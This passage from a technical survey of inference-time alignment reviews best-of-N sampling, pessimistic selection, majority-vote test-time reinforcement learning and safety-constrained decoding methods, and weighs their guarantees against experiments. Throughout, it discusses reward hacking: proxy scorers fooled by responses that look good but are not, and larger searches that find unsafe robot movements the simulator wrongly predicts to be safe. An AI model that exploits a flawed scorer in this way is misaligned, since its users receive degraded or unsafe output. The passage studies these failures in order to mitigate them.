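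In one group of tasks involving simulated people, however, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% between N = 30 and N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a banana-placing task, violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases because they show the effect clearly, and each banana figure is based on ten attempts. Still, a system could pass a test of average safety while getting worse at some tasks.

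Filtering out movements that the simulator predicted to be unsafe did not solve the problem. When the predicted positions of objects were noisy, the number of decisions in which an unsafe movement passed the filter and was selected rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. The filter used the same faulty predictions as the score, so a larger search found more unsafe movements that the simulator predicted to be safe.

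### Selecting less aggressively

The simplest remedy is to reduce N. In the example with fooling responses, reducing N from 100 to 10 raises the share of good responses from 37% to 88%. To choose N, Khalaf and colleagues use a set of responses with both proxy scores and true quality ratings. The operator needs this set only once, so a slower but more reliable judge can supply the ratings. The choice of N depends on the accuracy of those ratings, and the chosen value may not suit a different kind of prompt.

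Another remedy is to choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of the candidates. In the example, the top 10% of responses contains the 1% that are fooling responses and another 9% that are good, so the system returns a good response about 90% of the time, however many candidates it draws. With the top 30%, the figure is about 97%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that a method of this kind prevents the decline at large N. If the system chooses from the top 1/M of responses, no response becomes more than about M times as likely as under the baseline, and extra samples only make the cut-off more accurate.

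Huang and colleagues use a gradual version of this idea, based on *pessimism*, the principle of trusting a high score less when it may be an error. Their algorithm gives each response a probability proportional to

baseline probability × max(0, score − λ)/β.

The operator chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, λ is about 0.67 when β = 0.1. The adapted policy then never gives a poor response, and it gives good and fooling responses a little more than three times as often as before. About 97% of its responses are good. Best-of-100 does worse because it always picks the highest-scoring response, even when the margin is only 0.01.

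With β of order ε/√C, the algorithm falls short of the better policy by at most a constant times √C × ε, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The comparison policy can also be the baseline itself. C is then 1, and with β of order ε, the shortfall is at most a constant times ε. This bound does not grow with N, unlike the one for best-of-N. It is therefore a kind of safe-baseline guarantee, but the operator has to know how accurate the scorer is on each prompt, and the guarantee covers average quality, which may not capture rare harm.

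In the Phi-3-Mini experiment with the smallest scorer, pessimism turned a 5.6% loss on GSM8K into a 0.9% gain and reduced the loss on MMLU to 0.7%. With the two largest scorers, it made little difference on GSM8K. The comparison favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better in practice than Huang and colleagues' algorithm, either performing better or needing fewer samples.

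That paper also disputes the claim that best-of-N is theoretically inferior. It measures success by *win rate*, the probability that a judge prefers the adapted policy's response to the baseline's, with ties counting as half. By this measure, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Win rate suits chat and creative writing, where people can compare two responses more easily than they can score each one. It is less suitable for bounding harm, because it ignores how bad the losing responses are. A policy that is slightly better 90% of the time and disastrous 10% of the time has a win rate of 90%.

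Yu and colleagues apply pessimism to each response's score. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal features on typical responses from the baseline. A large prediction error probably means the response is unfamiliar, so they subtract the error from its score. On GSM8K, this raised peak accuracy to 82.6% and kept accuracy at 81.1% at N = 512, removing about four-fifths of the decline. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Using only the penalty and ignoring the score worked much better there, with accuracy falling from 22.9% to 22.1%.

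One example suggests why the penalty helps. The scorer ranked a long, incorrect answer first among 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer also lacked the required format, so part of the gain may come from favouring correctly formatted answers.

*Soft best-of-N* can select any candidate, but it is more likely to select those with higher scores. In Khattar and colleagues' robot tests at N = 75, it raised the safe completion rate from 48.7% to 53.0% and reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm responded too weakly. The improvement was much smaller when object positions were noisy. The best degree of softness depended on the type of error, which an operator may not know.

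### Learning the score from labelled responses

The results above take the scorer's error as given. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) instead ask when a system can learn from labelled examples alone to select good responses. Each example contains a prompt and k responses from the baseline, each labelled good or bad. On almost every prompt, the baseline must have at least a fixed probability γ of giving a good response.

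Drawing (1/γ) × log(1/η) candidates ensures that at least one is good with probability 1 − η. For γ = 0.3 and η = 0.01, 16 candidates are enough. Recognising the good one is harder. Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm learns to compare pairs of responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

Whether a system can learn to select good responses depends on the set of rules that might define a good response. Take d pairs of responses, each with a prompt. Suppose that for every choice of one winner per pair, the winners are good and the others bad under some rule in the set. Then labels on some pairs give no information about the rest. The largest such d is the set's *alignment dimension*. With 1,024 possible rules, it is at most 10, because 11 pairs would require 2¹¹ = 2,048 different rules. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a system can learn to select good responses with any desired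 reliability if and only if this dimension is finite.

Reward hacking is therefore avoidable in principle, given enough labels and a suitable set of rules. The number of labelled examples needed may depend on k, the number of candidates, so an operator who increases k may need more examples. The theorem also assumes that the true rule belongs to the set and that new prompts come from the same source as the examples. It covers only good-or-bad labels, so it does not distinguish a useless answer from a dangerous one.

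### Updating weights during use

Updating a model's weights during use, usually called *test-time training*, mostly has to work without correct answers. Niu and colleagues describe several alternatives, such as training the model to reconstruct part of its input, to give consistent answers to altered versions of a question, or to become more certain of its predictions. Training for certainty can reinforce mistakes, because a model that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time becomes more certain by always giving the first, whether or not it is correct.

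Test-time reinforcement learning creates its own reward by majority vote. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each question 64 times. The most common answer serves as the label, and every response that matches it gets a reward of 1. The system then updates the weights to make rewarded responses more likely, and repeats the process.

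The method can produce large gains. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems for the original model, ordinary majority-vote training, and TTRL-Guard, a more cautious version by Lin and colleagues.

| Model | Original | Majority vote | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

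Majority-vote training did not reduce accuracy for any of the three models on any of the four sets. However, Lin and colleagues found that the share of correct responses fell on 21.6% of individual problems. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved. Most of the improvement came from models more consistently giving the right answer to problems they could already solve.

A model's average accuracy can rise even as its accuracy on many problems falls. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 20% of the time, and its most common answer to the second is wrong. Training might move these figures to 100% and 0%, raising average accuracy from 40% to 50%. Before the update, several responses to the second question would probably have included a correct one, which best-of-N could have selected with a good scorer. After the update, best-of-N cannot help because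 the model never produces the correct answer.

After the updates, the Llama model did worse on 53.8% of the problems in the MATH-500 set, Qwen2.5-7B on 13.8% and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%. The Llama model's overall accuracy on the set still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. These tests cover only mathematics, so they do not measure whether the updates also changed how the models respond to harmful requests.

### When the majority is wrong

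When a model is usually wrong on a question, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time. A single response is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote over five responses is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority vote over 65 is wrong about 95% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If the model is right with probability at most ½ − g, a majority vote over m responses is wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mg²). If the model is right with probability at least ½ + g, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mg²).

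Extra votes therefore remove only the errors caused by an unlucky sample. They don't change the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong, and vote counts alone can't identify those questions, because a wrong answer can win by a large margin.

Repeated updates can reinforce a model's errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns the reward, becomes more common and wins the next vote more easily. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under majority-vote rewards, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. Lin and colleagues observed the same process in the Llama model on MATH-500. Among the problems that ended up worse or unsolved, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at the start of training and almost never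 in the final third.

A wrong label carries some useful information when there are more than two possible answers. If 30% of responses are correct, 35% share one wrong answer and the rest are scattered among other answers, the training correctly discourages the scattered ones. *CoRE* (2026) starts from the majority vote but finds a consensus in a more elaborate way. It beat ordinary voting by up to 7.5 percentage points when the vote was uncertain and roughly matched it when the majority was reliable.

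### Stopping before the vote settles

Early in training, the leading answer to a difficult question often changes from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues found that these changes become rare before accuracy visibly declines, so an operator can use their slowing as a warning without knowing any correct answers. On MATH-500, the correct answer could still take the lead during about the first third of training. Stopping all updates at that point would also give up later gains on questions where the majority answer is right.

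TTRL-Guard therefore treats each question separately. It reduces the reward while the leading answer keeps changing, and gives a small reward to other answers that receive at least a quarter of the votes. Once the votes on a disputed question have settled on one answer, it skips many of the remaining updates. For the Llama model, this reduced the share of problems on which the model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Because that share is still large, an improved average remains weak evidence that the update was safe for every kind of question.

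Wang and colleagues also make smaller updates when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. However, they designed it for samples in which a wrong answer wins by chance, and it can't correct a model that clearly favours a wrong answer. Correcting such a model takes outside evidence, which *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gets by using tools to check answers, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. An operator who keeps the original weights can also undo a harmful update, but needs some labelled questions to notice the harm, because agreement among the responses rises whether the majority is right or wrong.

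## What do the guarantees for safer decoding promise?

Best-of-N sampling and majority-vote training optimize a score without limiting the harm this may cause. Several other inference-time methods add a safety constraint and come with a theorem, but the theorems bound different quantities, and only some compare the adapted policy with a trusted one.

### Filtering out risky tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so a system can intervene before a harmful answer is complete. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) gives each possible next token a *value*, which is the probability that the response will be safe if the unmodified model (the baseline) continues from that token. The system drops every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

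Suppose the baseline starts a response with token A 80% of the time and token B 20% of the time. Responses that start with A are safe 95% of the time, and those that start with B are safe 20% of the time. Overall, the baseline is safe 80% of the time. With c = 0.3, the filter drops B, and the safe rate rises to at least 95%.

Einbinder and colleagues proved that a filter that uses the true values does not lower expected safety on any prompt. The proof works backwards from the last token. Dropping the lowest-valued options raises the average value, so the last choice is at least as safe as the baseline's. One token earlier, every option now leads to a continuation at least as safe as before, and dropping the lowest-valued options raises the average again. The same reasoning applies at each earlier token, back to the start of the response.

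A filter that used the true values would achieve more than the theorem promises. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so any threshold c above zero prevents the model from finishing an unsafe response. The filter also can't run out of options after the first token, because a token's value is the average value of the tokens that might follow it, and if that average is at least c, at least one of them passes. The ideal filter would therefore be safe every time, provided that some first token passes. But anyone who knew the true values could already judge perfectly whether a finished response is safe, and making that judgment is much of what makes safety difficult.

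### How often the filter disturbs safe responses

The filter also changes some responses that would have been safe without it, which can make them less helpful or coherent. Einbinder and colleagues bound the share of safe responses that the filter changes.

Suppose the baseline is safe 90% of the time and c = 0.3. Of 1,000 responses, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. Once a response's value falls below 0.3, it has less than a 30% chance of ending safely, so the responses whose value ever falls that low include, on average, at most three safe ones for every seven unsafe ones. At most 100 of these responses are unsafe, so at most about 43 are safe, or about 4.8% of the 900 safe responses.

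In general, the share is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p,

where p is the baseline's overall safe rate. Raising c to 0.5 increases the limit to 11%, and raising it to 0.8 increases it to 44%. The limit is also higher when the baseline is less safe. With c = 0.3 and a baseline that is safe only half the time, it is 43%.

### When the values are estimates

Nobody knows the true values, so Einbinder and colleagues train a small network to predict them from the model's internal activations. The two proofs don't cover these estimates. Suppose tokens A and B are equally likely and lead to safe responses 95% and 60% of the time. If the network estimates their values at 0.25 and 0.60, a filter with c = 0.3 drops A. Unless later filtering makes up for this mistake, the share of safe responses falls from 77.5% to 60%.

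Calibration restores the bound on needless interventions. The operator collects safe responses from the baseline, records the lowest estimated value in each, and picks the highest threshold that would have disturbed no more than a permitted share of those responses. With 860 safe responses and a limit of 5%, for example, the threshold may disturb at most 42. If future safe responses come from the same source, the expected share disturbed is at most 5%, however poor the estimates are.

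Einbinder and colleagues have no similar fix for the safety result. The calibration data contain only safe responses, so they can't be used to check whether the filter catches unsafe ones or what it replaces them with. A network that assigned values at random could pass the same calibration.

Small errors are harmless unless they move a token across the threshold. With c = 0.3 and errors below 0.05, the learned filter matches the ideal one as long as no true value lies between 0.25 and 0.35. But Einbinder and colleagues do not bound the largest error, and in their tests the predicted probabilities differed from the observed safe rates by 13 to 20 percentage points on average.

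The evidence for the learned filter's safety therefore comes from experiments. The table shows results on three sets of prompts, many of them harmful requests. The intervention limit is the largest share of safe responses that the calibrated filter may disturb.

| Prompts | Intervention limit | Safe, baseline | Safe, filtered | Responses left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 84% | 93.5% | 44% |
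| BeaverTails | 65% | 86% | 92.5% | 31% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 76% | 93.5% | 12% |

These substantial gains required loose intervention limits. With a 5% limit, the filtered model was about as safe as the baseline on the two datasets for which Einbinder and colleagues report this comparison. A 25% limit raised the safe rate on HH-RLHF to about 90% but made little difference on BeaverTails. An operator who wants a strict limit on needless changes may therefore get almost no extra safety.

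The filter withstood some additional error. Adding random noise as large as the estimates' own variation lowered the safe rate on PKU-SafeRLHF from 93.5% to 85%, still well above the baseline's 76%.

Llama-3.1-8B both labelled the network's training data and judged the final responses. Its labels matched the researchers' on 256 of 280 examples, but any kind of harm it consistently fails to detect would go unlabelled in both the training data and the results. Even by Llama's labels, the filter sometimes turned a safe response into an unsafe one, which could not have happened if the filter had used true values. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the baseline declined and suggested safe alternatives, but the filtered model began to describe how to make one.

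### A budget for each response

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents *InferenceGuard*, a system that aims to limit the harm in every response. A separate *cost model* scores the harm in a response as the language model writes it, and the total must stay within a fixed budget, set at 10 in the experiments. The system tracks the remaining budget and gives an infinite penalty to any response that exhausts it. This budget resets with each response, whereas Zonlex's accumulates over many visitors.

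The short safety proof relies on an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. If the lowest expected penalty is finite, the policy that achieves it must have zero probability of exceeding the budget, as measured by the cost model. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite penalty would make the average infinite. Most of the remaining theory shows that the system can search for this policy using the language model's internal state instead of its text.

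The theorem assumes that a policy with a finite expected penalty exists, and it applies only to the best such policy. InferenceGuard approximates that policy with a limited search. It draws 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter, and extends those in the same way until the responses are complete. In one version, a small network called a *critic* predicts whether an unfinished response will stay within budget, and a continuation passes if the predicted probability is above 50%.

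The search can fail even if the cost model is always right. If no continuation passes, the system tries again with different tokens, but after the last attempt it proceeds with the candidates it has, even though none passed. On a prompt where only 1% of continuations are safe, 128 independent draws would all be unsafe 28% of the time. The critic can also pass a continuation that later goes over budget, and in practice the infinite penalty is a large finite number.

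The table shows the share of responses within budget for two models. Beaver-7B-v3 had already received safety training, while Alpaca-7B had not.

| Model | Baseline | InferenceGuard without critic | InferenceGuard with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 29.47% | 88.14% | 91.04% |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | 75.89% | 99.7% | 100% |

InferenceGuard more than tripled Alpaca's safe rate, but about 9% of responses still broke a constraint that the ideal policy would never break. This is consistent with the theorem because the system never found the ideal policy. The 100% safe rate for Beaver doesn't confirm that the system found it there, because a system that failed on average once in 1,100 prompts would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 3,400 test prompts without a failure.

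"Safe" here means that the total cost is within the budget according to the same cost model that guided the search. The experiment therefore measures how well the search satisfies the cost model, which may not capture some harms. A high safe rate is also little evidence that the responses are useful. When one comparison method chose Beaver's tokens mainly for low cost, 98.4% of its responses were within budget, but their average reward was close to zero and the published examples are barely coherent.

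The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, so that a response can't exceed the budget and then fall back under it. Many of the average costs that Ji and colleagues report are below zero, so it is unclear whether the cost model meets this condition. The search is also slow. With the critic, average time per response rose from 1.1 to 71 seconds for Alpaca and from 1.2 to 39 seconds for Beaver.

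The experiments also show why a limit on each response differs from a limit on the average. Ji and colleagues tested a version of best-of-500 that subtracts a multiple of the cost from each response's score. With Alpaca, its average cost was −1.27, lower than InferenceGuard's −0.63 without the critic, but only 52% of its responses were within budget, compared with 88% for InferenceGuard.

### Putting a price on harm

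Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, choose such a multiple systematically. Their method, LARA, scores each response as

reward − λ × cost,

where λ acts as a price on harm. The operator samples several responses to each of a set of calibration prompts and searches for the λ at which the estimated average cost equals a limit, ρ. The search is easy because raising λ never increases the average cost of the policy that the theory describes.

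That policy multiplies the baseline's probability for each response by e^(score/β) and rescales the results, where a larger β keeps it closer to the baseline. Suppose the baseline gives a harmless response (reward 1, cost 0) half the time and a harmful one (reward 2, cost 1) the other half. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the reweighted policy gives the harmful response 73% of the time. Raising λ to about 0.6 reduces this to 60%, which meets a limit of ρ = 0.6.

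Chittepu and colleagues argue that λ keeps its exact meaning when a system chooses among whole responses, as best-of-N does. But best-of-N only approximates the reweighted policy, and the difference can be large. In the example, when λ = 0.6, the harmful response scores 1.4 and the harmless one scores 1. Best-of-4 therefore returns the harmful response whenever it appears among the four draws. This happens 94% of the time, far above the 60% limit, even though λ is correct for the reweighted policy. The operator could avoid this mismatch by calibrating with the measured harm of the responses that best-of-N returns.

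The approximation worked better in the experiments. With Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, best-of-N exceeded the cost limit when λ was below the calibrated value and met the limit when λ was at that value. Raising λ above the calibrated value reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

Even the theoretical link is weaker when a system steers token by token. Under the reweighted policy, the probability of the next token depends on every way the response could continue, which is too many continuations to add up. Token-level methods use rough estimates instead, so Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as a heuristic in that setting.

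LARA's finite-sample theorem bounds the error in λ, which does not itself bound harm. Its constants are also very large. Suppose rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search considers values of λ up to 2. The operator would need almost 7 billion sampled responses per prompt to bring just one term of the bound below 1. The theory also assumes that some policy has an average cost below the limit and that users' prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts.

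LARA limits only the average cost, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. The result also depends heavily on which models score the responses. On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-N with the calibrated λ had the best trade-off of the inference-time methods when scored by a separate pair of reward and cost models. But when GPT-4o-mini rated the responses, the scores for best-of-N barely changed whether λ was zero, at the calibrated value or higher.

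Chittepu and colleagues think that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. This may explain the difference, but the reduction in harm still has no support from the independent judge.

### Good enough on safety, best on everything else

SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. The idea comes from research suggesting that people often look for an option that is good enough in most respects rather than the best in every respect.

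In a small test of this idea, a scoring model rated responses on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of those rated −12 or higher to be harmless, so a threshold of −12 would still let some harmful responses through.

SITAlign applies its thresholds at each token. For each of ten candidate tokens, it completes the response with a reference model to estimate the final scores. It then gives each constraint a weight, much like LARA's λ, and favours tokens with a high weighted total. LARA calibrates λ once, while SITAlign recalculates its weights at every token, using an approximate formula for speed.

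The theorems for SITAlign bound how far its policy falls short of the ideal one on a combined score:

objective + weight × (constrained score − threshold).

One theorem assumes that the weights are exact, and another bounds the effect of approximating them. A policy can have a good combined score and still miss the harmlessness threshold. With a weight of 1, a policy with a helpfulness of 5 that exactly reaches the threshold has a combined score of 5, and so does a policy with a helpfulness of 6 that misses it by 1. The theorems therefore bound neither the constraint violation nor the loss relative to the unmodified model.

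The experiments used GPT-4 to compare each method's responses with the baseline's. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a method that maximises a weighted mix of objectives, but the other method did better on harmlessness. SITAlign's harmlessness constraint required a win-or-tie rate of 50%, which is a weak safety standard because the baseline's response could be less harmful on half the prompts.

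### Deferring to a more cautious model

A system can also switch between two models, much as a conservative bandit switches between a new action and the baseline. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a *Primary* model that is cheaper or more helpful and a *Guardian* that is more accurate or cautious. The Guardian can also be a person.

The Primary and Guardian models both score a fixed list of options. The system keeps every option whose Primary score is within a margin λ of the highest. If only one option remains, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among them. Suppose the Primary scores three options 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. With a margin of 0.05, the system uses the first option. With a margin of 0.15, the Guardian chooses between the first two, and with a margin of 0.6 or more, it chooses among all three.

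The loss is the Guardian's highest score for any option minus its highest score among the options it was allowed to consider. If it scores the three options 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and a margin of 0.15 excludes the last, the loss is 0.3. The operator uses conformal risk control, the calibration method that Prinster and colleagues adapted for capped policies, to find the smallest margin that keeps the expected loss within ρ.

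This guarantee holds for any pair of models, even with limited calibration data, provided that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. It is a kind of safe-baseline guarantee with the Guardian as the baseline. The expected loss is at most ρ, but the loss is measured only by the Guardian's scores, so choosing a harmful option counts as no loss if the Guardian scores it highly.

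Overman and Bayati tested the method on 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the Primary and the larger GPT-4.1 as the Guardian. They counted a loss when the Guardian would have answered correctly but the correct answer was not among the remaining options. The limit ρ therefore caps the expected drop in accuracy compared with always using the Guardian.

| Setting | Accuracy | Questions sent to the Guardian |
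|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 55.9% | 0% |
| ρ = 25 percentage points | 62.1% | 28% |
| ρ = 10 percentage points | 76.6% | 62% |
| ρ = 5 percentage points | 80.6% | 79% |
| Guardian alone | 83.3% | 100% |

Accuracy stayed within the limit in each case. With ρ = 10 points, for example, it was 6.7 points below the Guardian's, at about two-thirds of the cost. Choosing between the models at random for the same cost would have been 3.1 points less accurate. But at ρ = 25 points, random choice did slightly better than the calibrated margin.

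In a second test, the system chose between two existing responses to each prompt, one more helpful and the other safer. It met every limit on average, but the Guardian was a rule based on human safety labels, which a deployed system would not have for new responses.

Overman and Bayati studied only single choices from short lists, and they note that open-ended text would need a different measure of loss. An operator could sample N responses and treat them as the list, but the comparison would then be with the response the Guardian would choose from that list, which can be worse than the baseline's ordinary response.

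### Comparing the guarantees

None of these five methods uses the outcomes of earlier prompts to improve later responses. Their thresholds and other calibrated settings stay fixed unless the operator recalibrates them, so good results on earlier prompts do not let the system explore more on later ones. For comparison, the table also includes Conservative UCB and the capped policy of Prinster and colleagues.

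| Method | Quantity bounded | Compared with | Main assumption | Learns across rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value filter, true values | Expected safety | Baseline model | The system knows every token's true value | No |
| Value filter, calibrated estimates | Share of safe responses disturbed | Baseline model's safe responses | New safe responses resemble the calibration data | No |
| InferenceGuard | Total cost of each response | Fixed budget | The system finds the ideal policy, with a finite expected penalty | No |
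| LARA | Average cost | Fixed limit | λ is exact and the system samples from the reweighted policy | No |
| SITAlign | Shortfall in a combined score | Ideal constrained policy | A suitable reference model is available for estimating final scores | No |
| Conformal Arbitrage | Average loss in the Guardian's score | Guardian's favourite option | Short list of options, and new cases resemble the calibration data | No |
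| Capped policy | Average harm | Fixed limit, plus a stability term | Exact weights and a baseline within the limit | Only if the operator updates the policy |
| Conservative UCB | Total expected reward in every round | Share of the baseline's total | Each action has a stable average reward | Yes |

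## Can a conservative learner run on top of a language model?

An operator may want a deployed model to learn from experience without ever falling far behind the model it replaces. A conservative bandit algorithm could in principle do this. It needs a manageable set of actions, a baseline of known quality that it can return to, a reward after each round and valid confidence bounds. A language model has a counterpart to each of these, but some counterparts fit much better than others.

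### Choosing the actions

There are too many possible responses to treat each one as an action, though that is the most obvious choice. A bandit learns about an action by repeating it, and a model may never write the same long response twice. Almost every response would be untested, with a lower bound of zero.

Treating a whole way of responding as one action is more practical. The operator might prepare five sets of standing instructions, five decoding settings or five *adapters* (small sets of added weights that can be switched on and off). Each handles many requests, so the learner can estimate its average reward. This approach is valid as long as each adapter stays fixed. If the system keeps training an adapter during use, every update creates a new action, and results from before the update no longer give a valid lower bound on average reward.

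Suppose the frozen model gives acceptable answers 80% of the time, and α = 0.05. The learner must then average at least 0.76 acceptable answers per request. Each request that the frozen model handles adds 0.04 to the budget, while a blind trial of a new adapter can use up 0.76. The frozen model must therefore handle 19 requests to build up enough budget for one blind trial.

The adapter has given 88 acceptable answers in 100 trials. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of 0.88 − √(log(20)/200) ≈ 0.758 on its success rate, just short of the required 0.76. The learner must therefore still count each use of the adapter as a tiny loss, even though the adapter has done 8 percentage points better than the frozen model.

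Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible outcomes. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives a lower bound of about 0.81, which would pass. But both bounds are valid only for a single check planned in advance, and a conservative learner checks before every request. Wu and colleagues' simplest formula is valid throughout the run, but when adjusted for yes-or-no outcomes, it gives a lower bound of only 0.59 after 100 trials. If the adapter keeps succeeding 88% of the time, the bound exceeds 0.76 after about 800 trials, and covering those trials takes about 490 baseline rounds. A popular chatbot would handle the total of about 1,290 requests in minutes, but a specialist tool with 50 requests a week would need half a year.

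### Knowing and restoring the baseline

The frozen model is an excellent fallback for separate requests, because the operator can restore the original policy by switching off the adapter and removing any stored lessons. It is a weaker fallback in the middle of a conversation or a long task, where it has to continue from text the adapted policy wrote or files the adapted policy changed. The operator can avoid much of this problem by choosing one policy at the start of each conversation and counting the whole conversation as one round.

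The frozen model's quality is harder to establish. If testers accepted 400 of 500 answers, Hoeffding's inequality puts the upper bound on the model's success rate at about 85.5%. A cautious learner would then require a success rate of 81.2% from the adapter instead of 76%, so a lower bound of 81% on the adapter's rate would not be enough. The estimate also goes out of date if users start asking different questions.

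*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) reduces this penalty by bounding the difference between the two policies directly. Separate bounds can count the same error twice. For example, the estimated effect of today's mix of questions on success rates might be off by up to 10 points, and the estimated advantage of the adapter by up to 2 points. Separate bounds would allow for an error of 12 points in the adapter's success rate and another 10 in the baseline's. Since harder questions lower both rates together, the comparison needed for a 5% slack is uncertain by only about 2.5 points. Cheng's guarantee assumes linear rewards, so it would still need a suitable description of requests and responses.

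### Getting feedback

Feedback is where language models fit the bandit setting least well. A bandit algorithm receives a reward after every action, but many chatbot users never rate an answer, and those who do may not be typical. If dissatisfied users leave without complaining, a bad adapter can look better than the frozen model. A confidence bound does not correct for these missing complaints because it only accounts for chance.

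Asking users which of two answers they prefer may give a more consistent signal, but CLUCB's safety test does not work with these comparisons. Deb and colleagues proved in their study of dueling bandits that applying the test unchanged can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Comparisons measure only differences in quality, so a lower bound on total quality may stay loose no matter how much data is collected.

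Falling back by showing the baseline's answer twice also teaches the learner nothing, because the choice between identical answers is random. Deb and colleagues' algorithm instead pairs the baseline's answer with an unfamiliar one, so the learner keeps learning. Its safety test uses how far answers fall short of the best one, which the learner can infer from comparisons.

Deb and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds with 50 items and a slack of 5%. On average, their algorithm's total score never fell below 99.1% of the baseline's. An unconstrained learner fell to 83.9% early on, although its final regret was lower by more than a quarter. The proof does not cover these results, because the simulations used confidence bounds a twentieth as wide as the theory requires. The items were also synthetic, not responses from a language model.

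### OLIVIA: a bandit on a frozen model

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, put a linear bandit on top of a frozen language model that chooses software tools. The model works as a *ReAct* agent, which alternates between writing a short thought, choosing a tool and reading the result. Just before the model names a tool, OLIVIA takes its *hidden state*, the list of numbers from which the model would compute the next word. It then scores each available tool:

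estimated reward in this state + c × uncertainty of the estimate.

The estimated reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, with separate weights for each tool. The parameter c controls exploration. OLIVIA chooses the tool with the highest score. It receives a reward of 1 if the task still requires that tool and 0 otherwise, then updates the tool's weights without changing the language model.

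The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on four sets of tasks. The F1 score is 1 when the chosen tools match the reference list exactly.

| Tasks | Frozen agent | Plain bandit | OLIVIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 0.520 | 0.348 | 0.585 |
| TaskBench | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.205 |
| TaskBench-MM | 0.162 | 0.126 | 0.178 |
| BFCL | 0.272 | 0.242 | 0.366 |

With Mistral-7B, OLIVIA again scored higher than the frozen agent on all four sets, and the plain bandit again scored lower. Learning during use can therefore help, but switching from the frozen agent to the plain bandit would have cut the ToolBench score by a third.

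An average over all tasks can also hide early losses. The third task in one run asked for a short web link for a company event. OLIVIA chose six tools, all for films, video or music. When the same task came up again as task 935, OLIVIA found all three correct tools, after three misses. Yu and colleagues do not report how the frozen agent did on this task, but OLIVIA has no mechanism to limit early losses.

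### Adding CLUCB's test to OLIVIA

CLUCB's test would let the bandit choose the tool only if the lowest possible total reward still met the constraint. Otherwise, the frozen agent would choose.

The calculation is cheap. For each tool, the system would add up the hidden states in which the bandit chose it, including the proposed choice. Call this sum z. The tool's contribution to the lower bound is then

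θ·z − w√(zᵀA⁻¹z),

where θ contains the tool's estimated weights, A is a matrix that OLIVIA already keeps to measure uncertainty, and w sets the width of the confidence set.

Making this bound valid is much harder. Hu and colleagues warn against applying a conservative method's guarantee to a different problem without first checking the method's assumptions. Several of CLUCB's assumptions would be hard to satisfy in OLIVIA.

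OLIVIA's exploration setting, c, is chosen for performance, and a poor choice mainly slows learning. But if w is too small, the safety guarantee fails. A valid w depends on the number of features, and Mistral-7B's hidden state has 4,096. The worst-case regret of a linear bandit is of order d√T for d features and T rounds. With 4,096 features, d√T exceeds T until about 17 million rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing for shorter runs. Compressing the hidden state to 20 features would reduce that threshold to 400 rounds, but a linear formula might then fit poorly.

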